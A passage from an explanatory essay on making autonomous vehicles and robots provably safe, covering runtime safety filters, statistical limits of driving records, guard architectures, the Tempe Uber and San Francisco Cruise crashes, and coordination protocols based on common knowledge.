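| Filter that expects other cars to keep their speed | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| Filter with set-based prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| Filter with set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

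The filter has to consider everything that other cars might do. When it considered only their most likely movement, the car still crashed in about a fifth of the runs (second row). With the rules about safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits added (last row), the car spent about a quarter of its time on emergency actions and, in the lighter traffic, travelled 86 metres on average instead of 114. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the one in front, so it had to brake hard first.

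The filter takes 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o, so the check adds almost no delay. Its guarantee depends on the list of other vehicles, which came from the simulator. The motorway had no parked vans, although one of the traffic rules Lin and colleagues formalised limits speed based on how far the car can see.

A runtime monitor can also link a proof about a simple model to complicated software. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied one to Autoware, an open-source driving system used in research and on real roads. He studied the component that steers the car and controls its speed along a planned path. Its code is too complicated to prove correct directly, so he used KeYmaera X to prove that, in a simpler model, a vehicle that meets certain conditions at every step stays close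 to the arc leading to its next target point and can always reach that point at about the right speed. He then checked recordings of Autoware to see whether the real software had met those conditions.

Ishii tested Autoware in two simulators, using 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, and divided each drive into short stretches that ended at a target point. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, Autoware met all the conditions and reached its target in 83.9% of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. At every tolerance Ishii tried, whenever Autoware met all the conditions, it reached the target. In about 1% of stretches it broke a condition but still reached the target, which in a moving car would have been a false alarm. A tolerance of 0.05 metres reduced the 83.9% to 63.9% and the 77.3% to 43.7%.

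This is good evidence that an engineer can trust the monitor when it raises no alarm. But Ishii ran it on recordings after the drives, so it could not intervene, and he leaves intervention to future work. Of the 163 routes, 7 in one simulator and 19 in the other produced no recordings because planning or control failed, and the percentages exclude them. The monitor also checks only whether the car follows its path, so it would raise no alarm if Autoware accurately followed a path into a car behind the van.

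### What a driving record can show

Lin and colleagues' 30 runs without a collision would be weak evidence without the calculation behind them, because a driver that crashed in 9.5% of runs would still have a 5% chance of completing 30 in a row without a crash. The same arithmetic applies to relying on any car's record alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. If p is the chance of a fatal accident in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers, an engineer needs a record that a car with the human accident rate would achieve at most 5% of the time, so pn must be about 3. At 10.9 fatal accidents per billion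 miles, that means driving about 275 million miles without a fatal accident. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate only 30 million miles for the same comparison. They assume a human rate of fatal accidents about three times as high, and they use the average distance a human drives per fatal accident. They treat this distance as a minimum, because a car no safer than a person would have a 37% chance of covering it without a fatal accident. They also think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises their figure to 30 billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar view of the target and quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen. He considered a tenfold improvement insufficient because driverless cars would still cause about 320 deaths a year in Germany.

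A safety record also applies only to one version of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count of miles has to start again after any change to the planning code, because nobody can tell whether the change introduced a new fault. Simulated miles don't solve this, because a simulator that predicts one version's accident rate perfectly may be wrong about the next. The new version might occasionally make an odd movement that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may never have modelled how people react to it.

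Aircraft makers have a similar target, about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and they do not meet it by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failure. If they are 95% confident from its design that it contains no serious faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure. They can then start with a few vehicles and use each year's record to justify a larger fleet the next year. This would greatly reduce test miles, but the initial confidence has to come from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone understands a trained network well enough.

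Less serious accidents are more common, so operators can compare them much sooner. Suppose that human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where a robotaxi fleet drives. Over 10 million miles, a fleet no safer than they are would average 30. If the fleet had only 12, that would be strong evidence of an improvement, because a fleet with the human rate would have 12 or fewer only about once in 6,000 times. Human drivers would average only about 0.1 fatal accidents over the same distance, so the fleet's record would provide almost no direct evidence about deaths.

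The comparison is fair only if the human figure comes from similar streets, hours, weather and cars, and if both sides count crashes the same way. People do not report every minor collision, while a company's sensors may record them all. Some harm doesn't appear in collision figures. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents reported by San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders.

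A car can also perform well on average and still fail in a particular condition. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car and took pairs of images from the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or with a low sun. They blended each pair to create a continuous range of disturbances, then calculated how far the steering could drift at any strength in the range, which no finite number of test drives can establish. They found that a network could pass a check at the two ends of the range even though its worst errors lay in between. The finding is preliminary, because the car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour on two simulated roads, and a blended image may not look like real thin fog.

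### When the guard also has to see

Neither testing nor analysis gives enough confidence in a large network, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting it as little as possible, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Engineers surround the AI with guards, simpler components that check its actions and can override them. They build and verify the guards with the same methods used for aircraft software. Bloomfield and Rushby call the alternative the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers try to gain confidence in the AI itself, for example by training and testing it more carefully.

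Guards work well when they need only a few facts. A drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a permitted area, and an ordinary navigation system can check its position and turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task to make a guard possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track so it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles.

The medicine robot could have such a guard too. Its tray could have a lock that the pharmacy's computer opens only after checking that the order is current and blocking any changes to it until the handover. The robot would then be unable to hand over the wrong dose, whatever it believed about the order, if anything. In the original story, the tray would have stayed shut. Late medicine can harm a patient too, so the guard would also have to alert the nurse.

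A car on an open road is much harder to guard, because the guard needs to locate other road users. If the guard uses the same model of the surroundings as the AI driver, it inherits that model's mistakes. An RSS check can confirm that the car is 43 metres behind the vehicle in front, but it cannot keep the car a safe distance from a vehicle that the perception system has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of guard unassurable, even if engineers can prove that its code is correct.

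A guard could instead have its own simple sensors and conventional software, as many automatic emergency braking systems do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions, the danger car A faces. A simple guard may also brake hard unnecessarily, for example when it detects a cardboard box.

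Another option is to use two perception systems that work differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on this to reach their target of one fatality per billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. If each system has a 1 in 31,600 chance of a dangerous error in a given hour, and the errors are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody can feasibly test whether the errors are independent, and that some scenes are difficult for every system. If such a scene came up once in 10 million hours and defeated both systems, the joint failure rate would be a hundred times the target. The repeated sensor readings at the crossing had the same problem, but here the whole safety argument depends on the errors being independent.

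Bloomfield and Rushby propose protecting a car much as a nuclear power station is protected, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third, simpler one shuts it down in an emergency. The car would have an AI driver, an AI safety system that perceives its surroundings differently, and a conventional emergency backup. The two AI systems would not have to be reliable enough to guarantee safety, but they would have to make emergencies rare enough that passengers tolerate the backup's crude interventions. Because one backup may not suit every situation, they suggest several, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. A verified detector would choose between the backups. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this task rather simple, but they describe only an architecture, not a working car.

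At the hidden crossing, the backup could do part of its job without recognising anything. Lidar measures how far its beams travel before they hit something, so whether the obstacle is a van or a hedge, a conventional program can work out which stretches of the side road the beams have not reached and limit A's speed accordingly. Letting A go is harder, because the program has to establish that 38 metres of road are empty, and a dark, wet car may reflect too little light for the lidar to detect.

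## What accidents show about gaps in a system's model of the world

All five approaches described so far depend on a list that someone has drawn up, whether of possible worlds, beliefs, states of the road, facts to probe for or limits on how others drive. Their supporters disagree about how much harm a gap in the list does and how best to repair it.

The definition of K guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true, but only if the model includes the actual world. If the verifier left that world out, the calculation covers only the remaining worlds, and the verifier can conclude that the agent knows something false. For example, it could prove that A knows it is safe to go at the moment a child runs out from behind the van. A reviewer could find no mistake in the proof, but A's "knowledge" would be a false belief.

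Li and colleagues give a rule for transferring a guarantee from a model to a real machine. If the model satisfies the guarantee, and the assumptions hold for that machine in its surroundings, then the guarantee holds for the machine. They count a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out to be false. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not count, because no observation could contradict it.

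Investigators have reconstructed two crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, in enough detail to show what information each car received, what its software concluded, and which approach would have caught the error.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data and listed the labels the software had given her.

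| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
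| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

Two design rules produced these predictions. The software gave each labelled object a typical goal, and the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed, so each change left it without the two or more positions needed to detect sideways movement.

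The software never labelled her a pedestrian, though that label might have helped. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the omission to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, because the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The software could predict that someone would cross between crosswalks only if it had continuously labelled that person a pedestrian.

The SUV had the sensor data it needed in time to stop. The system reported no sensor faults, and the recorded speeds show that the SUV was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the crash. Braking as hard as the software normally allowed, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, it needed about 42 metres to stop. Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and told the NTSB that the new version labelled her a pedestrian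 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is the company's own result, and it does not show which of the new software's many changes mattered.

Suppose we verify what the SUV knew 2.5 seconds before impact, using a model in which an object labelled "bicycle" can only ride along its own lane or stand still. The SUV's lane stays clear in both cases, so verification would show that the SUV knows its lane will stay clear. If the model also includes a person wheeling a bicycle across the road, the same label and position fit that case too, so the SUV does not know that its lane will stay clear.

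The verifier could also have made the opposite mistake by using a model with perfect recall, in which the car remembers all her positions. Together, those positions show that she is crossing, so the model would wrongly credit the car with knowing this. A proof about this car would have needed a local state that left out the positions its software had discarded.

Checking the software's decisions against its beliefs would have found nothing wrong with the first part of the drive, because the software had concluded that the object was not in the SUV's way and drove accordingly. But 1.2 seconds before impact it concluded that a collision was imminent and then, by design, suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to intervene. After the delay, the software was designed to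 brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. An engineer who checked the design against the requirement "if you believe a collision is imminent, brake" would have found the violation before anyone drove the car.

Degrees of belief might have handled the changing labels better. Suppose the car had started with a 1% probability that the object was crossing its lane, and each new position was ten times as likely if the object was crossing as if it was riding along the road. If the positions count as independent evidence, three of them raise the probability to about 9%, then 50%, then 91%. But Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, so no amount of evidence would have raised it from 0%. A probabilistic model that gives no probability to people crossing between crosswalks has the same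 gap as a logical model that leaves them out.

The SUV already had a simple safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on.

### San Francisco, October 2023

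On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet.

In January 2024, Cruise released a report by its lawyers with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He warns that readers should assume both documents present the company as favourably as possible.

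| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | the woman crosses the taxi's lane | predicts that she will be clear in time, and accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | she is in the Nissan's lane | predicts paths for her and the Nissan that are consistent with a collision, but does not consider one |
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her | still tracks her as a pedestrian |
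| −2.0 | the Nissan is carrying her | loses track of her, then detects her intermittently |
| −0.78 | she lands in the taxi's lane | does not brake yet |
| −0.25 | the taxi is about to hit her | commands braking and steering |
| 0 | the taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | records a side collision |
| 1.78 | the taxi stops | |
| 1.83 | the taxi moves off | starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | a rear wheel has been turning out of step with the others | detects a fault and starts to stop |
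| 8.8 | the taxi stops for good | |

Before the impact, the software compared each road user's predicted path with the taxi's route, but did not compare those paths with each other. It did not account for a collision between two other road users that would throw one of them into the taxi's lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian either. It also calculated that the taxi could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman adds that the taxi had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or otherwise act to protect the pedestrian.

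The decision to move off again came from a chain of errors.

1. The taxi's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar at close range, and the software's record of her position was wrong.
2. From that position, the collision software concluded that something had hit the side of the taxi.
3. For a side collision, its rules called for pulling over in the outermost lane, not an emergency stop.
4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software looked for another place to stop.

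The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the taxi throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not identify or track them.

Whether the taxi "knew" that somebody was under it depends on what counts as its local state. If that includes the raw camera images, the taxi had the information, and a person looking at the images could have concluded that somebody was there. If it includes only the tracked objects, the taxi could not tell a person lying under it from one it had knocked aside. A verifier whose model included only the possibility that the person had been knocked aside could have proved that the taxi knew it was safe to pull over.

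If the taxi's beliefs had been checked against a rule such as "after a side collision, pull over", the taxi would have passed, because it believed there had been a side collision. A stricter rule would have exposed the fault. Koopman recommends that after a collision a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be under it. This requires a positive belief, as the platoon agents needed before they changed lane. Cruise's software treated every struck object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, yet it let the taxi move without establishing where that person was. The rule can also be worded as "do not move until you have located whatever you hit", so that nobody has to foresee a person under the car.

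A degree of belief would have helped only if the software could assign a probability to "under the taxi". Even then, repeated readings after the impact would have added little, because they would have come from the same blind area. A probe might have found the legs in the activations of the image-processing network, since the software did detect them briefly. The published analysis does not settle this because it describes objects and tracks, not activations.

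Of the approaches, the fifth has the strongest case here. A rule that the taxi must stay where it is after hitting anything other than a vehicle would have prevented the dragging, whatever the software concluded about the impact. A kind of guard also ended the dragging. One of the taxi's rear wheels was turning out of step with the others, and the software responded to this as a vehicle fault. The fault contained no information about a person, but without the software's response the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. The response came only after the taxi had been dragging the woman for about four seconds.

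### The official findings on Cruise

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car could pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, had been investigating the wider question of whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The document closing the investigation, *ODI Resume* (2025), cites 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, and three caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA closed the case on 14 January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise no longer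 had any cars on public roads.

The recall covered only what a car does after a collision. It did not change how the software responds to a pedestrian in a crosswalk, or to a collision between two other road users in the next lane. The investigation therefore ended without a public finding on the gap in the system's model of the world before the impact.

Neither company's driving record had revealed the fault. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Cruise described the October collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA's total of three injuries does not match that claim, perhaps because the two counts cover different cars or periods.

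### Adding the missing situations

The obvious response is to add the missing situation to the model, which would have been easy in Tempe. The wide strip between the carriageways had brick paths that looked like a walkway, and four signs forbidding people to cross the road there, so the city apparently expected some people to try. In a 24-hour count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on about 500 feet of the road, which has no pavement. An event nearby had probably raised the numbers, but people on foot were clearly not unusual there.

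The San Francisco collision was harder to foresee, and Cruise employees used phrases like "insane hypothetical" to describe tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman responds that developers' opinions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby are less confident that such engineering is enough. They call hazard analysis an inexact science and say that stating the assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of building a system.

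Each situation added to the model also makes it larger. A pedestrian thrown from the next lane could land in many places and at many speeds, and the software would need to consider this for every pedestrian near every car. Describing events more loosely, without listing their causes, can avoid some of this growth. For example, the model could include a possible world in which a person appears in the car's lane within one second of a collision in the next lane. This would cover a thrown pedestrian, a fallen cyclist and someone jumping clear.

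### Assuming more about unknown objects

Loosening the description further leads to the conservative rules of the fifth approach. Uber's software assumed that an unknown object would not move, which is the least cautious assumption possible. The opposite assumption is that it can move in any direction, up to some speed.

How often the SUV would have to brake depends on how fast it assumes an unknown object could move. At 45 mph, the SUV needed 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in about 2.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 3 metres in that time, so the SUV would have to start braking for any unknown object within about 3 metres of its path. If the object might be someone running at 5 metres per second, the distance is more than 10 metres, and the SUV would have to slow down for almost everything beside the road. Assuming walking speed would have been barely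 enough in Tempe, because the woman was about 3 metres from the point of impact when the SUV had to start braking. In practice, the rule would need a margin for the SUV's width and the delay in its brakes.

Fear of unnecessary braking was also why Uber suppressed emergency braking. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests that removing the delay caused less unnecessary braking than the company had feared. The evidence is limited, because Uber changed other parts of the software at the same time and was testing at no more than 25 mph.

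Staying put after a collision is the cautious choice, but a stationary taxi can block a road or an ambulance, and Cruise had already faced criticism for cars that became stranded in traffic. Koopman's compromise is for the car to wait briefly while remote staff look at the scene. A few minutes of blocked traffic is minor compared with the injuries in San Francisco, but the case for waiting would be weaker if the rule also stopped a car every time it touched a plastic bag.

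### Noticing that an assumption has failed

Engineers can also leave the gap in the model and watch for signs that the model no longer fits. Both crashes produced such signs. In Tempe, the label changed back and forth between "vehicle" and "unknown object" for about a second, while the software still assumed it could identify the object. A runtime monitor could count the changes and slow the car when there were too many, without having to recognize the object as a person. The changes started 3.8 seconds before impact, which left enough time to stop.

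In San Francisco, a self-driving taxi tracked a person for more than half a minute, then lost track of her just after another car hit her a few feet away. Because people do not vanish, a monitor could treat a lost track as evidence that somebody is still nearby. The software lost her 2 seconds before the taxi hit her, and braking had to start at least 0.78 seconds before that impact. A monitor would have had about 1.2 seconds to respond, which is enough for a computer.

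This reply works only when the system can detect some sign of the missing situation. The medicine robot has no sign of the changed order, and a car has no sign of a hidden child until she steps out. Monitors also need a threshold, because if labels change back and forth dozens of times on an ordinary drive, the car will keep slowing unnecessarily, and engineers will be tempted to add a delay like Uber's. Whether the monitor is practical depends on how often such changes occur on uneventful drives, which neither crash report shows.

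### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Two crashes, both in the United States, are limited evidence. Uber's car ran experimental software from 2018, and Cruise has closed. The crashes show that a system whose sensors work can still fail when its model leaves out a situation, but not how often this happens with the robotaxis now on the road or with hospital robots.

In a better test, a developer would publish its assumptions before any accidents happened, such as "objects in a traffic lane move along it" and "after a side collision nobody is under the car". Independent investigators would then sort every later crash and near miss by whether a listed assumption failed, an unlisted one failed, or something else caused it. If nearly all involved listed assumptions, engineers would have found most of the gaps, and monitoring the list would be worthwhile. If unlisted assumptions kept failing,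 engineers would have reason to rely less on proofs from models and more on safeguards that need few facts about the world.

Statisticians can estimate how complete a list of known incident causes is. If investigators have sorted 1,000 incidents by cause, and 40 of the causes have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident has a new cause is roughly 40 in 1,000, or 4%. This estimate, known as Good–Turing, assumes that conditions stay the same, so a new city or software version would make it less reliable. Most of the data would come from near misses, since Cruise had more than a thousand reported conflicts with pedestrians but only five collisions.

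Investigators would also need to replay recorded sensor data themselves, changing one thing at a time. Uber and Cruise each reported that new software would have acted differently, but each company ran its own test. An outside investigator could restore the discarded positions in the Tempe data and see whether the car would have braked. For the medicine robot, the recording would have to include the pharmacy's messages and the nurse's screen as well as the robot's memory.

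## Whether a system must know what others know

Supporters of the five approaches also disagree about how much car A has to find out about car B. Engineers who favour rules about speed and distance think A needs only B's position and its limits, such as its top speed and how hard it can brake. A can then allow for everything B might do within those limits, whatever B knows. Logicians who study groups of agents reply that B's next move depends on what B knows, including what it knows about A. They think a car that ignores this will often wait for dangers that cannot arise, and will sometimes rely on a driver who hasn't seen it. The medicine delivery example supports the logicians, because the nurse's only mistake was about what the robot knew.

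### Two robots and one bed

Agents can fail at some tasks even when each of them has all the relevant facts. Halpern and Moses analyse an example, the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in the 1970s. Two generals are on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will.

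Two hospital robots would have the same problem if they had to lift a patient's bed over a step, one at each end, and agreed by radio when to lift. If only one lifts, the patient slides off. Because messages can be lost, no exchange of messages can make lifting safe, even if every message happens to arrive.

1. If no message arrives, the robot that did not make the plan has never heard of it, so it doesn't lift.
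2. Now assume that k delivered messages are never enough, and suppose that some protocol makes the robots lift after k + 1.
3. The robot that sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so it lifts either way.
4. The robots always lift together, so the other robot must also lift either way. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

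Any protocol that prevents one robot from lifting alone therefore prevents both from ever lifting. Halpern and Moses explain this by proving that when the generals attack, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking, and that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge.

Acknowledgements at the crossing can never produce common knowledge either, but the cars don't need it. The messages add levels of nested knowledge, most of which don't affect what the cars do.

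| Delivered message | New knowledge | Effect on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| B: "I will give way" | A knows that it is safe | A can go |
| A: "Received" | B knows that A knows | B can stop repeating its message |
| B: "Received your reply" | A knows that B knows that A knows | none |
| Each further reply | one more level | none |

The crossing is easier to handle than the bed because the danger comes from both cars going, so a car that is unsure can wait. The danger with the robots is that one acts without the other, so neither can act safely while unsure. Alpturer and colleagues relate junctions to mutual exclusion, the problem of keeping two computer processes from using the same resource at once. In such problems, it can be enough for each agent to act only when it knows that acting is safe.

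B still has a problem if it wants to take its promise back. If A hasn't moved after several seconds, B cannot tell whether A missed the message or is about to pull out. B could ask A to release it from the promise, but if the radio has failed, both cars would wait forever. A better solution is to put an expiry time in the promise. Say B promises to give way until five seconds past noon, and the cars' clocks differ by at most 0.05 seconds. A needs 2.3 seconds to get clear from a standstill, so it may rely on the promise only if it starts by 2.65 seconds past noon on its own clock. B waits until its own clock shows five seconds past noon and then drives on, without needing to find out whether A received the message.

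### Weaker kinds of agreement

Machines can fail to reach common knowledge even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses consider two machines whose messages arrive either at once or after a fixed delay. If the delay is 0.1 seconds, the sender has to wait 0.1 seconds before it knows that the receiver knows. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another 0.1 seconds. The machines complete ten rounds in one second, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so they never reach it.

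Uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge. If every message took exactly 0.1 seconds, its contents would become common knowledge 0.1 seconds after sending. Messages would also create common knowledge if the machines shared a perfect clock and each message stated when it was sent. Real clocks and radios are never perfect, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems cannot gain common knowledge of anything new. People can't either, because listeners never take in an announcement at exactly the same instant.

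People and machines coordinate every day. Halpern and Moses explain this by showing that most tasks need something weaker than common knowledge, and they define three such weaker states.

| State | Condition that produces it | Coordination it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge within a time window | every message reaches everyone within a window of fixed length | everyone acts within that window |
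| Eventual common knowledge | every message arrives in the end, with no time limit | everyone acts sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | messages arrive within a known time, and the clocks roughly agree | everyone acts at a stated time on their own clock |

Timestamped common knowledge would be enough for lifting the bed. If messages always arrive within 0.1 seconds and the robots' clocks differ by at most 0.05 seconds, one robot can send "lift when your clock shows noon" at least 0.15 seconds before noon. The robots then start within 0.05 seconds of each other, which is close enough if the bed can tilt slightly.

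All these conditions require guaranteed message delivery. If messages can get lost, no protocol that ever lifts the bed can guarantee even that the second robot will eventually lift after the first does. The robots can still lift together with high probability. If the radio loses one message in ten and the losses are independent, a robot that sends the plan five times before lifting will lift alone about once in 100,000 attempts. If a thick wall causes the losses, all five messages may be lost. A safer design would make each robot stop as soon as it senses the bed tilting. This needs no agreement between the robots, which supports the engineers' side of the dispute.

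Agents can also share common knowledge without sending any messages. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all had to learn it. A rule that every manufacturer builds into its cars could work the same way.

### Cars that settle right of way among themselves

Alpturer and colleagues use a shared rule of this kind to replace traffic lights with radio. Their model leaves out speeds and distances. Cars queue in the lanes leading into a junction, and in each round the car at the front of each queue goes or waits. A move is defined by the lane a car comes from and the lane it leaves by, and a list specifies which moves are compatible, meaning two cars can make them in the same round. An imaginary adversary decides when cars arrive and which transmitters fail, so the proofs must cover every pattern of arrivals and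 failures the model allows.

The designer chooses a policy that permits certain moves in each round. An ordinary traffic light is one such policy, and another gives priority to lanes with an ambulance. Every car then enters if it knows that it is at the front and that its move is either permitted or harmless. A move is harmless if it is compatible with the moves of all cars about to enter that are either permitted or earlier in an agreed order of lanes. The order rotates, so every lane regularly comes first.

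In the simplest version, the policy permits nothing, so everything depends on the order. Each car at the front of a queue broadcasts its lane and its intended exit. Suppose cars from the south, west and north all want to drive straight, traffic keeps to the right, and the order this round is south, west, north.

| Car | Every message arrives | The south car's transmitter fails |
|---|---|---|
| South | goes | goes |
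| West | waits, because its path crosses the south car's | waits, because a silent lane may contain a car |
| North | goes, because the south car is not in its way and the west car must wait | waits, because a silent car from the south might turn left across its path |

The failure delays the north car but does not cause a collision. Without any radio, the cars would behave as in the last column, and Alpturer and colleagues prove that the best protocol in that case is essentially a traffic light.

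The general rule has three proven properties, provided that all cars count the rounds together and can work out the policy and the order. No two cars ever make incompatible moves (safety). Every car eventually gets through (liveness) if the policy and the order treat lanes fairly. In the simplest version, every car gets through because each lane regularly comes first, and its front car can then go without hearing from anyone. The protocol is also optimal in a particular sense, whether or not transmitters fail.

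Defining "optimal" was harder, because a wasteful protocol can meet the obvious definition, which is that no other safe protocol gets every car through at least as early and some car earlier. Suppose a car waits two rounds for no reason, and two cars that arrive later use its presence to settle which goes first. If the first car left at once, the later cars could not tell it had been there, and in some situations one of them would have to go later than before. Alpturer and colleagues therefore compare two protocols at the first round in which they differ. The better one lets through every car that the other does in that round, and at least one more. No protocol that uses the same messages beats theirs on this measure.

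The word "know" appears only once in the rule, so the rule involves no nested knowledge. The other cars also act on what they know, but a car can predict their actions because they all run the same program on the same messages. In the model, a broadcast from the front of a queue reaches either every car at the front of a queue or none of them, because transmitters can fail but receivers cannot. The front cars therefore always have the same list of messages, and this is common knowledge among them. At the hidden crossing, by contrast, B could not tell whether A had received its message. If a van blocked the signal to one car but not another, the cars would calculate from different lists. Alpturer and colleagues believe their methods also work when receivers fail, but their theorems about failures cover only transmitters.

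The results are proofs, not simulations or road trials. In the model, a car clears the junction in one round, never breaks down, and never meets a pedestrian. A car without a radio can take part if it follows the policy, for example by obeying the traffic light.

### Knowing a neighbour's braking distance

*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) compares cars that know more about their neighbours on a motorway with cars that know less. Each car has a safety envelope, which is its length plus the distance it needs to brake to a stop. Traffic is safe if no two envelopes overlap, which is stricter than requiring that no cars collide.

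In one version, every car can see its neighbours' whole envelopes. To change lanes, a car first claims a space in the next lane, much as a driver uses an indicator. If the space overlaps another car's envelope or claim, the car withdraws its claim. Otherwise, it reserves the space, moves over within a fixed time and gives up its old lane.

In the more realistic version, a car knows its own envelope but can see only the physical size of the others. Suppose the nearest car behind in the next lane is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 75 metres to stop, so a gap of 50 metres looks empty but isn't safe. Only the car behind knows its own braking distance, so the car ahead broadcasts a request before moving over. The car behind checks that its envelope does not reach the claimed space and that it isn't changing lane itself. If it answers "yes", it refuses other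 cars' requests for the gap until the manoeuvre is over. If it answers "no", or doesn't answer in time, the first car withdraws its claim. If no car behind is within view, the first car can move over without an answer.

Hilscher and colleagues prove both versions safe for any number of cars, considering at most two cars at a time. Only the step from a claim to a reservation could create an overlap, so they show that this step never does. The proofs assume that traffic starts out safe, that every car keeps a safe distance in its own lane, and that every car runs the same lane-change program. The proof for the version with requests also assumes that each car can see at least as far as the longest envelope on the road.

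These proofs do not show that a car ever changes lane, since two cars that kept claiming the same gap and withdrawing would satisfy them. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (2018) addresses this. In *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2017), Linker checked a safety proof for motorway traffic in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. When he relaxed the assumptions about sensors, he had to change the constraints on the cars' controllers to keep traffic safe.

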